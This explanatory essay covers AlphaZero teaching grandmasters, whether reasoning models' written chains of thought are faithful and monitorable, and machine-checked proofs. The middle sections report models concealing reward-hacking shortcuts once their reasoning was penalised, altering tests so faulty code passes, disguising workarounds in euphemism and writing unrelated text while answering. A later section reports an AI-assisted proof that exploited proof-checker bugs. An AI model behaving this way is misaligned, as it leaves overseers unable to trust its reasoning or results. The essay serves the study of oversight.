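The pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each began by solving four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations, but no name or explanation for the concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues report the scores anonymously, as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

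| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, though one by only a single puzzle. No comparison group practised on unrelated puzzles. The researchers acknowledge that the puzzles varied in difficulty, so the second set may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned a general lesson, such as to distrust the obvious move. Testing each player on both a concept they had studied and one they had not would help to separate these explanations.

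### A bishop's detour

The details of the puzzles make it more plausible that the players learned something specific. In one puzzle, most players would move White's bishop directly to a good square, as the grandmaster did. AlphaZero first moves it to a different square, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreats it to the good square. This takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance leaves a weakness near Black's king. In one continuation, White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, but only because the pawn has moved.

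The grandmaster called the detour "clever" once AlphaZero's calculations showed its purpose. The grandmaster had solved none of the first four puzzles for this concept, but solved two of the four new ones. Provoking a pawn with a bishop is an old trick, but Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero's way of combining it with a long-term queen sacrifice may be new.

The lesson failed to teach another concept, which involved playing for space and active pieces instead of winning back lost material. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but did not see all the ideas behind it. In a new puzzle after the lesson, the same player rejected AlphaZero's move because Black could reply by holding on to the extra material. AlphaZero's analysis had included that reply and evaluated it as leaving Black's rook badly placed.

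In other puzzles, players mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose a different one. Schut and colleagues suspect that the players had learned the concept but still favoured familiar strategies. Beginners learn to control the centre, bring out their pieces and get the king to safety, and these rules influence which ideas a player considers. AlphaZero never learned such rules. Its training also did not reward quick wins, whereas a tired human player who is ahead will often simplify the game to finish it.

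On this account, AlphaZero and the grandmasters have many of the same concepts but differ on when each one matters. The researchers also found links between AlphaZero's concepts and concepts people had already labelled, such as space and the recapture of pieces. What the grandmasters learned therefore seems to have been well within human capacity, though people had not yet learned it.

These results may not apply to every concept in AlphaZero. The teachability filter removed any concept that a weaker network could not learn from examples, so the study never tried to teach people the hardest ones. The researchers also looked only for concepts that correspond to a single direction in the activations, so they could have missed any represented in a more complicated way.

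### From chess to beliefs about the world

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because people can check a claim about a chess position much more easily than a claim in science or medicine. Marking answers against AlphaZero's moves is reasonable because AlphaZero plays better than any person. A grandmaster who doubts one of its moves can also test the move by playing the position out. Outside chess, learning to agree with a machine is much less useful unless people have another reason to trust the machine.

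Some real-world subjects are fairly similar to chess in this respect. Suppose a model sorts medical scans by an unnamed pattern that predicts which patients will have a stroke. Doctors could study examples until they sorted the scans as the model does, then follow new patients for five years to see which ones have strokes. They would learn as the grandmasters did, but with slower feedback.

Suppose a model labels ancient chronicles as reliable or unreliable. Historians could study its choices and learn to reproduce them, but nobody will ever find out what happened in most of the events the chronicles describe. A historian who matched the model every time would have learned its concept but still not know whether the labels were right. Evans-Pritchard likewise learned to run his household by the poison oracle, which was no evidence that the oracle worked.

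The pupils in the chess study were also unusual in having spent most of their lives on chess. AlphaZero could supply as many worked examples as they had time to study, whereas a historian has far fewer chronicles to work from, and a doctor may see only a handful of cases of a rare disease.

The chess lessons also left the players' basic assumptions alone. They came closest to challenging one when they asked a grandmaster to give up a queen for lesser pieces, but players already treat the queen's value as a rule of thumb and ignore it when they calculate that another move is better. Everyone involved agreed on how the pieces move and what counts as winning. A machine with different basic assumptions about the world would be much harder to learn from in this way, because the pupils would judge its worked examples by their own assumptions. For example, when Powell and Donovan built a robot in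 front of QT-1, QT-1 concluded that the Master had made the parts.

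## Does a model's written reasoning show how it reaches its conclusions?

AlphaZero's pupils saw its moves and calculations but got no explanation of why it preferred them. A reasoning model, by contrast, may write several pages about a problem in ordinary language before it answers, but reading them may not reveal its assumptions. Readers may be unable to follow the text, or they may follow it easily and not realise that it leaves out what led to the answer. The model may also use familiar words in a sense that readers don't expect.

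### Why the text is readable at first

A model first learns to predict human text, which includes worked examples, forum arguments and laboratory notes. When developers then start rewarding it for solving problems, it works through them in the same style, because it has learned no other. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), a Google DeepMind team says this early training is why models still tend to think in language that people understand.

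Models also have to write out long calculations, because a network has a fixed number of layers and can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces the next word. It writes down intermediate results and reads them back, as most people do with long division. The talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* gives this need as a reason to expect AI agents to put their plans in writing. The DeepMind team points out that the need shows only that the information must be somewhere in the text. Someone doing long division could write the numbers in a private notation.

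But rewarding a model only for correct answers does nothing to keep its written reasoning readable. The model may drop words, switch languages or do more of its reasoning in its activations.

### Notes that nobody else can read

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained to reason by reward alone, without first showing it examples of good reasoning. The model's score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from about 16 per cent to over 70 per cent, but its reasoning mixed languages and was hard to read. When DeepSeek trained a successor, it added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered performance.

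Reasoning that mixes languages is a mild problem, since a translator can deal with it. Arun Jose found a worse one in a 2025 study of fourteen reasoning models. Many of them, though not Claude, wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, and then gave readable answers. When Jose forced a model to answer from only the legible parts of its reasoning, its accuracy fell by 53 per cent. This suggests that the illegible passages helped the model reach its answers, although cutting pieces out of any argument may spoil it. When models attempted the same question several times, their less legible attempts were no more accurate than the others, so some of the illegible text may have served no purpose.

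Shorthand can also hide an assumption. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a physics problem about unstable particles flying towards a detector. A third of them arrive when their Lorentz factor, a measure of how much their motion slows their decay, is 20. The question is what factor would let two-thirds arrive. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote little more than

20 × ln(3) ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2) ≈ 54.2

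(OpenAI had also given it an odd instruction about capital letters, which it may have been trying to avoid.) A physicist can reconstruct the argument. The surviving fraction falls exponentially with the time that passes for the particle, so the two fractions correspond to ln 3 and ln(3/2). The calculation also assumes that the particles travel at practically the speed of light at both factors, which Sol never wrote down. The newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did not make this approximation and got 54.13. Here the assumption was harmless and an expert could spot it, but a reader who didn't know the physics would not have known it was there.

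*On Thinkish, Neuralese, and the End of Readable Reasoning* suggests that models could gradually drift away from readable language. Hardly anyone today can read a sentence by the ninth-century King Alfred, although each generation understood its parents and its children. Speakers shorten what they say when listeners will still understand it, and these changes accumulate. However, each new model that learns from human text starts close to ordinary language again, unless its developers also train it on an older model's notes. Google's latest model still writes readable reasoning by default, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the company's safety report.

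### Readable reasoning that leaves out the reasons

A chain of thought is "faithful" if it gives the considerations that actually led to the answer. Reasoning can be very useful even when it is imperfectly faithful. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues looked for reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way developers did not intend, such as altering a test so that a faulty program passes. They had a weaker model, GPT-4o, read a stronger model's reasoning as the stronger model wrote code. Monitoring the reasoning could catch far more hacking than monitoring only the stronger model's actions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several companies and institutes, recommends this kind of monitoring but accepts that it misses some misbehaviour.

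A training error at Google showed how reading a model's reasoning can fail to reveal what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 per cent, so a person reading the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

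In Google's account, quoted at greater length in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61 per cent fall is in how often hacking-related terms appeared. Over the same period, signs of hacking in the model's solutions became 26 per cent more common. Suppose the number of shortcuts grew in the same proportion, from 100 to 126. Readers would have learned of about 89 of the original 100 and missed about 11. By the end, they would still have learned of most shortcuts, about 80 of the 126, but would have missed about 46, roughly four times as many as before.

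In a comparable run that did not expose the reasoning to the penalty, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the effect might be larger or smaller elsewhere. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes accidents at Anthropic similar to Google's.

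Developers may cause models to leave things out of their reasoning even if they never penalise the reasoning itself. In the toy experiments of *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, researchers penalised models for mentioning a certain kind of cheating in their final output. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning too, even though it mattered to the task. The same network writes both texts, which makes this result less surprising.

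### How can anyone tell what is missing?

To find an omission, researchers need some other way of knowing what affected the answer. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, designed tests that provide one. In one kind, the researchers change something, such as adding a hint to a question, and see whether the model's answers change. A second model, the monitor, then reads the reasoning and has to judge whether the hint made a difference. Other tests ask the monitor which steps the model took on a problem with few possible solutions, or whether it cheated at a coding task. The researchers combine two success rates:

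g-mean² = (share of real cases the monitor detects) × (share of other cases it correctly clears)

A monitor that detects 80 per cent of hacks and clears 90 per cent of honest solutions scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every solution scores 0, because it clears none of the honest ones.

On these tests, a monitor that read only Astra's reasoning did worse than one that read only Sol's across most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and more often wrote nothing or almost nothing. When Astra wrote at length, the gap closed on several tests but not all. In one set of health questions involving a patient's opinion, the researchers' change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument for each answer. Such an argument might be medically sound, but a reader would wrongly conclude that the change had not affected the answer.

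Astra's final answers to these questions acknowledged the influence more often than Sol's did. The reasoning a model writes for itself therefore does not always disclose more than its answer to the user, so readers should compare the two.

### Ordinary words in a foreign sense

In the best-documented case of models giving a word a meaning unfamiliar to people, a small one, Gemma and Gemini treated "lack" as a request for brevity. But that word appeared in a prompt, and there is less evidence from models' reasoning. In the comments on *OpenAI detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, readers puzzled over the word "depurate" in a model's notes about some code. In English it means "purify", which didn't seem to fit. Some wondered whether it was a secret code, and others thought the task was so easy that the notes might not matter. A simpler explanation may be that the word came from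 Spanish, in which programmers use *depurar* to mean "debug". If so, the model was using an unusual word for an ordinary concept.

Euphemism causes a similar problem even when the words are ordinary. In one test, OpenAI gave models coding tasks that they could not complete honestly. Sol tended to write that it was bypassing the constraint, whereas Astra often described the same kind of workaround as normal modularisation (dividing a program into separate parts). OpenAI does not take this as proof of deliberate concealment. It may be closer to what people do when they call a late payment a cash-flow adjustment, and readers can learn to recognise such euphemisms.

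A private code would be far more serious, because readers would think they had understood the text. Schulz (2025) treats hidden messages, gradual drift in language and "alien reasoning" as separate threats to monitoring. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary text about something else. Researchers could look for subtler codes by replacing words in a model's notes with synonyms and letting it continue. If the model did as well with "purify" as with "depurate", it was probably relying on the usual meaning. If its answers got worse, it had been using the word in a way that the dictionary doesn't explain. This test could show that a word had a private meaning, but not what that meaning was.

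### Why OpenAI can rely on the text less

OpenAI has relied heavily on written reasoning to find out how its models behave in situations unlike their training. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, an essay by the company's chief scientist, explains the idea. If developers reward results and leave the reasoning alone, training gives a model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the reasoning from users mainly to protect it from pressure to supervise what it contained. But Pachocki writes that the company's ability to rely on this evidence is shrinking, for three reasons:

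1. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so it is harder to leave the reasoning alone.
2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Better training on text has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

In the toy experiments, penalising outputs also affected another kind of text, which shows why mixing matters. There are direct measurements for the other two reasons.

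OpenAI measured how well models can control their written reasoning by giving them questions along with harmless instructions about how to reason, such as to use only lowercase letters. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent of cases, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Although writing in lowercase hides nothing, readers trust a chain of thought partly because they assume that the model can't easily control how it looks, and that assumption is much weaker for Astra. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has even more control, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist.

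OpenAI asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near the window, then answered correctly. The text was legible but unrelated to the answer, which shows that Astra could both control what it wrote and find the answer without writing out its reasoning. Recalling a name takes little reasoning, but Astra can do a much wider range of tasks without writing than earlier models could. Results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of such tasks, measured by how long they would take a person, may have grown about tenfold.

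OpenAI found that as models became better able to work without written reasoning, they also gained more control over what they wrote in it. OpenAI is confident that neither direct grading of the reasoning nor a change in the network's design explains the increased control, and it is still looking for the cause. The link makes some sense, because a model that doesn't need its written reasoning can write anything there. Astra still seems unable to hide its reasoning when a task requires writing it out, so written reasoning remains most informative on the hardest problems.

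Pachocki's reasons do not include models having developed concepts that people can't understand. The title of his essay refers to a mind that was produced by a different process from ours and may extend human principles to new situations in ways people would not. He thinks the problems with monitoring may be solvable, perhaps by combining written reasoning with tools that read activations directly.

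### Reasoning without words

A model could also be built to do long reasoning without writing words. Normally, the model picks one item from its vocabulary at each step, and that item becomes the next input. Later steps can use some earlier activations, but the final result of a step can return to the first layer only as the chosen item. With a vocabulary of 100,000 items, each choice carries at most about 17 bits of information, because 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one item. The activation behind that choice might contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total, though the model may not use all that capacity.

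A model that reasons in continuous internal states feeds its activation back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta tried this in 2024 with GPT-2, a small, older language model. They began with written chains of thought and gradually replaced the steps with activations. The resulting model did better than one that reasoned in writing on a logic task that required searching among many paths, but worse on school arithmetic. A single internal state could apparently keep several possible next steps open, whereas a written step usually commits the model to one.

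Researchers often call continuous reasoning "neuralese". It would leave no text to read, although its concepts might still be entirely human. In September 2026, leaked changes to the design of OpenAI's models briefly made the outlook for monitoring seem even worse than it was, according to the commentary *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*. However, the examples OpenAI has published from Astra are in words, and so is Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning. Continuous reasoning remains an extreme case that these models gradually approach as they do more of their work between one word and the next.

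### What can a reader learn about assumptions?

Suppose a historian asks a model whether a charter dated 1150 is genuine. The model writes that the charter's blue initial contains Prussian blue, a pigment first made in the early eighteenth century, and concludes that the charter is a forgery. The historian can check the date of the pigment and see that the conclusion also depends on nobody having repainted the initial later. But she can't tell from the text whether the model believes that nobody did or never considered it. The model might even have decided that the charter was a forgery because most charters from that abbey are, and then used the pigment to justify its conclusion.

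She can find out more by changing the case. If she adds a record showing that a restorer repainted the initial in 1820, a model that relied on the pigment should become less sure that the charter is a forgery. If its confidence doesn't change, something else was supporting its conclusion. She could then remove the abbey's name and ask again to see whether the answer changes. Guan and colleagues' hint tests use the same method, which works whether or not the model's notes are faithful.

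Models' written reasoning includes some of their assumptions, such as the suspicion that they are being tested. When OpenAI had Astra redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks, its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6 per cent of them, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol. The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation, but the institute could not tell how far this affected what Astra did. A written suspicion shows that the idea came up, but not that the model acted on it. The Google run is a reason not to assume that a suspicion had no effect just because the written reasoning does not mention it.

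If a model writes that it might be in a test, it is treating that as an open question. It doesn't treat its basic assumptions that way, so a reader is more likely to find them by comparing many pieces of its reasoning than by studying one closely. For example, if a model discussed a thousand disputed documents and favored the chemical evidence over the written records every time, a historian could infer a rule that the model had never stated. If she only wants to know whether a particular charter is a forgery, she can send its initial to a laboratory and ignore the model's reasoning.

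## Can people check a conclusion without sharing the reasoning behind it?

Mathematicians sometimes have an even better test than a laboratory, because a computer program can check every step of a proof that nobody has read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis is a famous conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he published about 17 million lines of computer code instead of an ordinary proof. Someone who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need almost 24 years to read it. The organisation that develops the checking program announced the next day that it had "full confidence" in the proof.

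### How a proof checker works

Alpöge's code was in Lean, a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a program to check them. Lean has two main parts. The large part translates what a person or a model has written into a minimal logical language, filling in routine steps. The small part, called the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* compares the kernel to an auditor, who can establish that a company's accounts balance without knowing anything about its business. A sound kernel rejects a faulty step whether the error came from the model or from the translation.

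How a proof was found therefore doesn't matter to someone checking it. A model might find one using concepts that no person shares, or by guessing, but the finished proof contains only steps of a kind that people accept.

Human referees can rarely be as certain about a very long proof. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Twelve referees spent four years checking the proof and were 99 per cent sure it was correct. Hales then started a project to check it by computer, which finished in 2014.

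AI models now write such formal versions quickly. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which says roughly that a wave can focus very sharply only for a short time. IT之家's *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, dates the proof to 18 October and its formal version in Lean to the next day.

Earlier that month, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is extremely hard. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Mathocalypse* that this proof also has a Lean version. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the manuscripts, none of which had a Lean proof, according to thezvi in *New Math from OpenAI*. This pattern is what one would expect if formal proofs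 are more reliable, but three withdrawals are too few to measure how much more reliable they are.

### A counterexample that fits on a page

Some machine results are so easy to check that people hardly need Lean. A polynomial map turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is never zero, anyone who knows the output and roughly where the input was can work out the input exactly. The Jacobian conjecture was that the output alone would then determine the input.

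Checking a conclusion might differ from sharing the reasoning behind it, much as knowing a car's position on the floor plan of a multi-storey car park differs from knowing exactly where the car is. The same position exists on every storey, so you also need to know which storey the car is on.

In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample that the model Claude Fable had helped to find:

F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy), y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z )

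A short calculation shows that the determinant is −2 everywhere. But the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. Anyone who remembers school algebra can confirm this on paper. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the map in Isabelle, a different proof checker.

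These checks show that the conjecture is false without explaining why. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the example looks like a massive miracle. One would expect the determinant of such a map to vary from point to point, but about 1,300 coefficients all happen to cancel. Others had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao worked through it in terms he found more natural.

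His version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Three different inputs give the product (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because the linear factor could be t − 1, t − 2 or t − 3. But if the linear factor's root stays away from the quadratic's two roots, a small change can't turn one of these inputs into another, so a person who knows roughly what the input was can still recover it from the product.

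This map has too many inputs, so Tao restricts it to a three-dimensional slice. A change of coordinates turns the right slice into ordinary three-dimensional space, which gives the counterexample. Tao can confirm this step by calculation but has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Mathematicians were certain of the result before they understood it, and their understanding is still incomplete.

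### The statement and the rules

A proof checker can only check the statement it receives. Suppose somebody wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but their definition of "prime" accidentally includes every odd number. The proof then takes one line, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. The checker would accept this proof, but it wouldn't establish the intended claim about primes.

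*Asking the Right Question* (2026) argues that comparing a formal statement with its intended meaning takes much less work than checking a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, has a proof of hundreds of pages but a very short statement. The Riemann hypothesis was also an easy case, because Lean's shared library already contained a one-line definition of it that Alpöge had not written.

The comparison is harder if the library lacks the necessary concepts. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) added the missing geometry as explicit assumptions. Lean then certified only that the conclusion followed from those assumptions, and specialists still had to judge the assumptions themselves. People can also disagree about whether a theorem answers the original question. According to Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*,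 mathematicians were having this debate about OpenAI's proof on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, although nobody had found a gap in its logic.

Nobody can make the comparison if the statement is secret. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in a precise mathematical sense. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. OpenAI said it had finished a Lean version, but the blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* complains that outsiders could not tell exactly what "existence" meant.

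People must also share the rules of proof. The Riemann proof relies on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean uses one of them, the axiom of choice, to derive "A or not A", which intuitionists do not accept in general. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so an intuitionist can at least see what accepting the theorem would involve.

Finally, the kernel itself must work. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. The disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, so Lean accepted it. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the developers as saying they produced a fix within an hour of receiving a bug report.

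Mathematicians can guard against such bugs by running a proof through several independently written kernels, since different programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Yet Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the false proof also passed a separate checker called nanoda. According to the Lean (2026) release notes, nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar had exploited a different one in it at the same time. Independent kernels protect well against accidents, but less well against a system that searches for anything the checkers will accept, because it can look for a different weakness in each one.

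Every kernel accepted the code for the Riemann proof, and nobody has found signs of such a trick. Andrew Sutherland, who ran the checks at MIT, put the chance of something odd at "approximately zero".

### Which proof did Lean check?

People who want to know why a theorem is true usually read the written proof, but this may differ from the one the kernel checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a GPT-6 model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, since at x = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When they asked the model to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result. Someone who heard only that Lean had accepted the proof might think the original argument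 was sound.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof. The paper bounds one function using four extra derivatives of another, whereas the Lean code uses five and a different infinite series. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

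The theorem holds either way. But a mathematician who reads the paper to learn how the proof works may be studying an argument that nobody has checked. Models' chains of thought can mislead readers in a similar way.

### What mathematicians say they lose

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) contains a declaration signed by Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. They argue that solving famous problems was always a means to understanding. A solution used to be a reliable sign that somebody had new ideas, which other mathematicians would discuss, simplify and eventually teach to students. If machines produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, a solution is no longer a sign that anyone has understood anything new.

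Henry Yuen had worked on one of the problems that OpenAI's models solved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he complains that the paper presenting the solution explains routine material at length and then introduces the crucial idea deep in the text, as if it were obvious. The Lean proof gives him no understanding at all. A mathematician in this position knows that the theorem is true but may not know which part of the proof would help with the next problem. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI calls its October manuscripts "a form of raw research data", and it has asked outside experts to organise groups to interpret them.

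Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects that people will be able to check conclusions without sharing the reasoning behind them. In *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. For instance, the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, and no single mathematician can fully absorb it.

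Nguyen is right that nobody needs to hold a whole proof in mind, but a machine's proof may have parts that nobody has ever understood. People wrote the classification, so somebody presumably understood each part of it at the time.

### Mochizuki and the abc conjecture

Before proof checkers existed, mathematicians could confirm a proof only by understanding it, and sometimes they could not agree on whether they had. The abc conjecture is about whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c, such as 3 + 125 = 128. The different primes that divide these three numbers are 2, 3 and 5, and their product, 30, is much smaller than 128. Roughly, the conjecture is that such cases are rare.

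In 2012, Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted a proof based on a new theory he had developed alone over many years. *Mochizuki's inter-universal Teichmüller proof has been published (Update)* (2020) describes workshops in 2015 and 2016 that failed to make the theory understandable. The German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix then travelled to Japan to discuss it with Mochizuki, and concluded that the proof had a serious gap that nobody could repair. According to Spektrum's *Streit unter Mathematikern*, Mochizuki replied that they had treated different objects as if they were the same. In 2021, a journal that Mochizuki edits published the proof, though the other editors said he had taken no part in the decision.

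By August 2026, most experts still considered the conjecture unproved and the theory flawed, according to Spektrum's *Eine neue Geometrie*. Few would discuss it publicly. Benjamin Collas, a mathematician in Kyoto, is organising a research year for 2027 and 2028 so that specialists can at least talk about the wider field.

Experts cannot agree on whether Mochizuki's human-written proof works. The Riemann proof is far longer and was produced with a machine's help, but nobody disputes its steps, because Alpöge put it into a form in which an agreed procedure can check every step. If Lean accepted a faithful version of Mochizuki's proof, the dispute about the abc conjecture would be over, even if Scholze and Stix still found the theory baffling. A failed attempt would settle less, because his supporters could blame the translation into Lean.

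### Bridges and loans

Outside mathematics, no program can settle a question so completely, but people can often agree on a test. Suppose a model examines 2,000 bridges and lists 40 that it predicts will crack within a year, for reasons no engineer can follow. If 2 per cent of bridges normally crack in a year, about one bridge on a random list of 40 would crack. If 30 of the model's 40 crack, its predictions are evidently much better than chance. The engineers can check this without sharing the model's reasoning, as long as they and the model use the same definition of a crack and the list is recorded before the year begins.

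Such a test is weaker than a proof, because the model might fail on bridges made of a new kind of steel. The test also supports the model's predictions much more than it supports whatever theory lies behind them.

People may also spoil the test by acting on the prediction. If they reinforce all 40 bridges and none cracks, they can't tell whether the model was right. People who heeded the Zande oracle's warnings against journeys had the same problem. A bank that uses a model to reject loan applicants can avoid it fairly cheaply by lending to one in fifty of them, chosen at random, and counting how many repay.

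### Disagreements without a test

Suppose a model concludes that it is always wrong to create a being that will suffer, however good the rest of its life would be. People can check whether the model applies this principle consistently and whether its facts about suffering are correct. But they can't test the principle itself by observing a result, as they can test a bridge design by seeing whether the bridge cracks. The same applies to many claims in metaphysics and religion, such as the claim that a perfect copy of a person would be the same person.

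In "The Logic of Deep Disagreements" (1985), the American philosopher Robert Fogelin explained why arguments about such claims may fail to resolve them. In his view, ordinary argument works because people share a large background of beliefs and ways of settling disputes. Two people who disagree about when a bus leaves, for example, can look at the timetable. In a deep disagreement, people lack the shared background needed to settle the dispute. One of his examples is abortion, where two people may agree about all the biology, make no mistakes in reasoning, and still disagree about whether a foetus has the moral standing of a person.

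Fogelin, drawing on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, similarly concluded that argument cannot resolve such deep disagreements and only persuasion is left. He did not count every long or bitter dispute as deep. Mochizuki and his critics have disagreed for years, but presumably they accept the same basic rules of proof.

Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that people who lack common ground can create some by discussing smaller questions together. Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that even a deep disagreement can have a rational outcome, because both sides can suspend judgement. These are good replies when a decision can wait, but they help less if a hospital has to decide this week whether to follow a model's advice about a patient who cannot speak for himself.

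A proof checker can make such a disagreement clearer without ending it. In 2013, Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo used computers to verify that the conclusion follows from the premises in a later version of the logician Kurt Gödel's argument for the existence of God. But an atheist can still reject the premise that necessary existence is a "positive" property, in Gödel's special sense. The computers were more useful in checking Gödel's original version, where they found that the premises contradict one another.

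### Does a good record carry over?

If people can't check a machine's views on ethics, they might trust those views because the machine has been right about everything else. Bayes' rule, which says how evidence should change the probabilities of competing hypotheses, shows what is wrong with this proposal. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂,

P(H₁ | record) / P(H₂ | record) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(record | H₁) / P(record | H₂)]

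Suppose a system has answered 100 checkable questions, all correctly. It might be right 99 per cent of the time on any subject. It might be equally good on checkable questions but poor on all others. Or it might be right only half the time on everything.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of 100 correct answers | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable everywhere | 60% | 37% | 67% |
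| Reliable only where checked | 30% | 37% | 33% |
| Unreliable | 10% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

The record practically rules out the last hypothesis, so the probability that the system is reliable everywhere rises a little. But the record is equally likely under the first two hypotheses, so the first remains exactly twice as likely as the second, and another million correct answers to checkable questions would not change that ratio.

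Ordinary training could easily produce a system that is reliable only where people can check it. Developers can reward a model for valid proofs and working code because they can check both. On questions that nobody can check, they can only reward answers that seem good to raters. The model might then become excellent at mathematics but learn only to give answers people like about ethics. Similarly, the robot QT-1 in Asimov's story "Reason" controlled the energy beam faultlessly, but this was no evidence for its belief in the Master.

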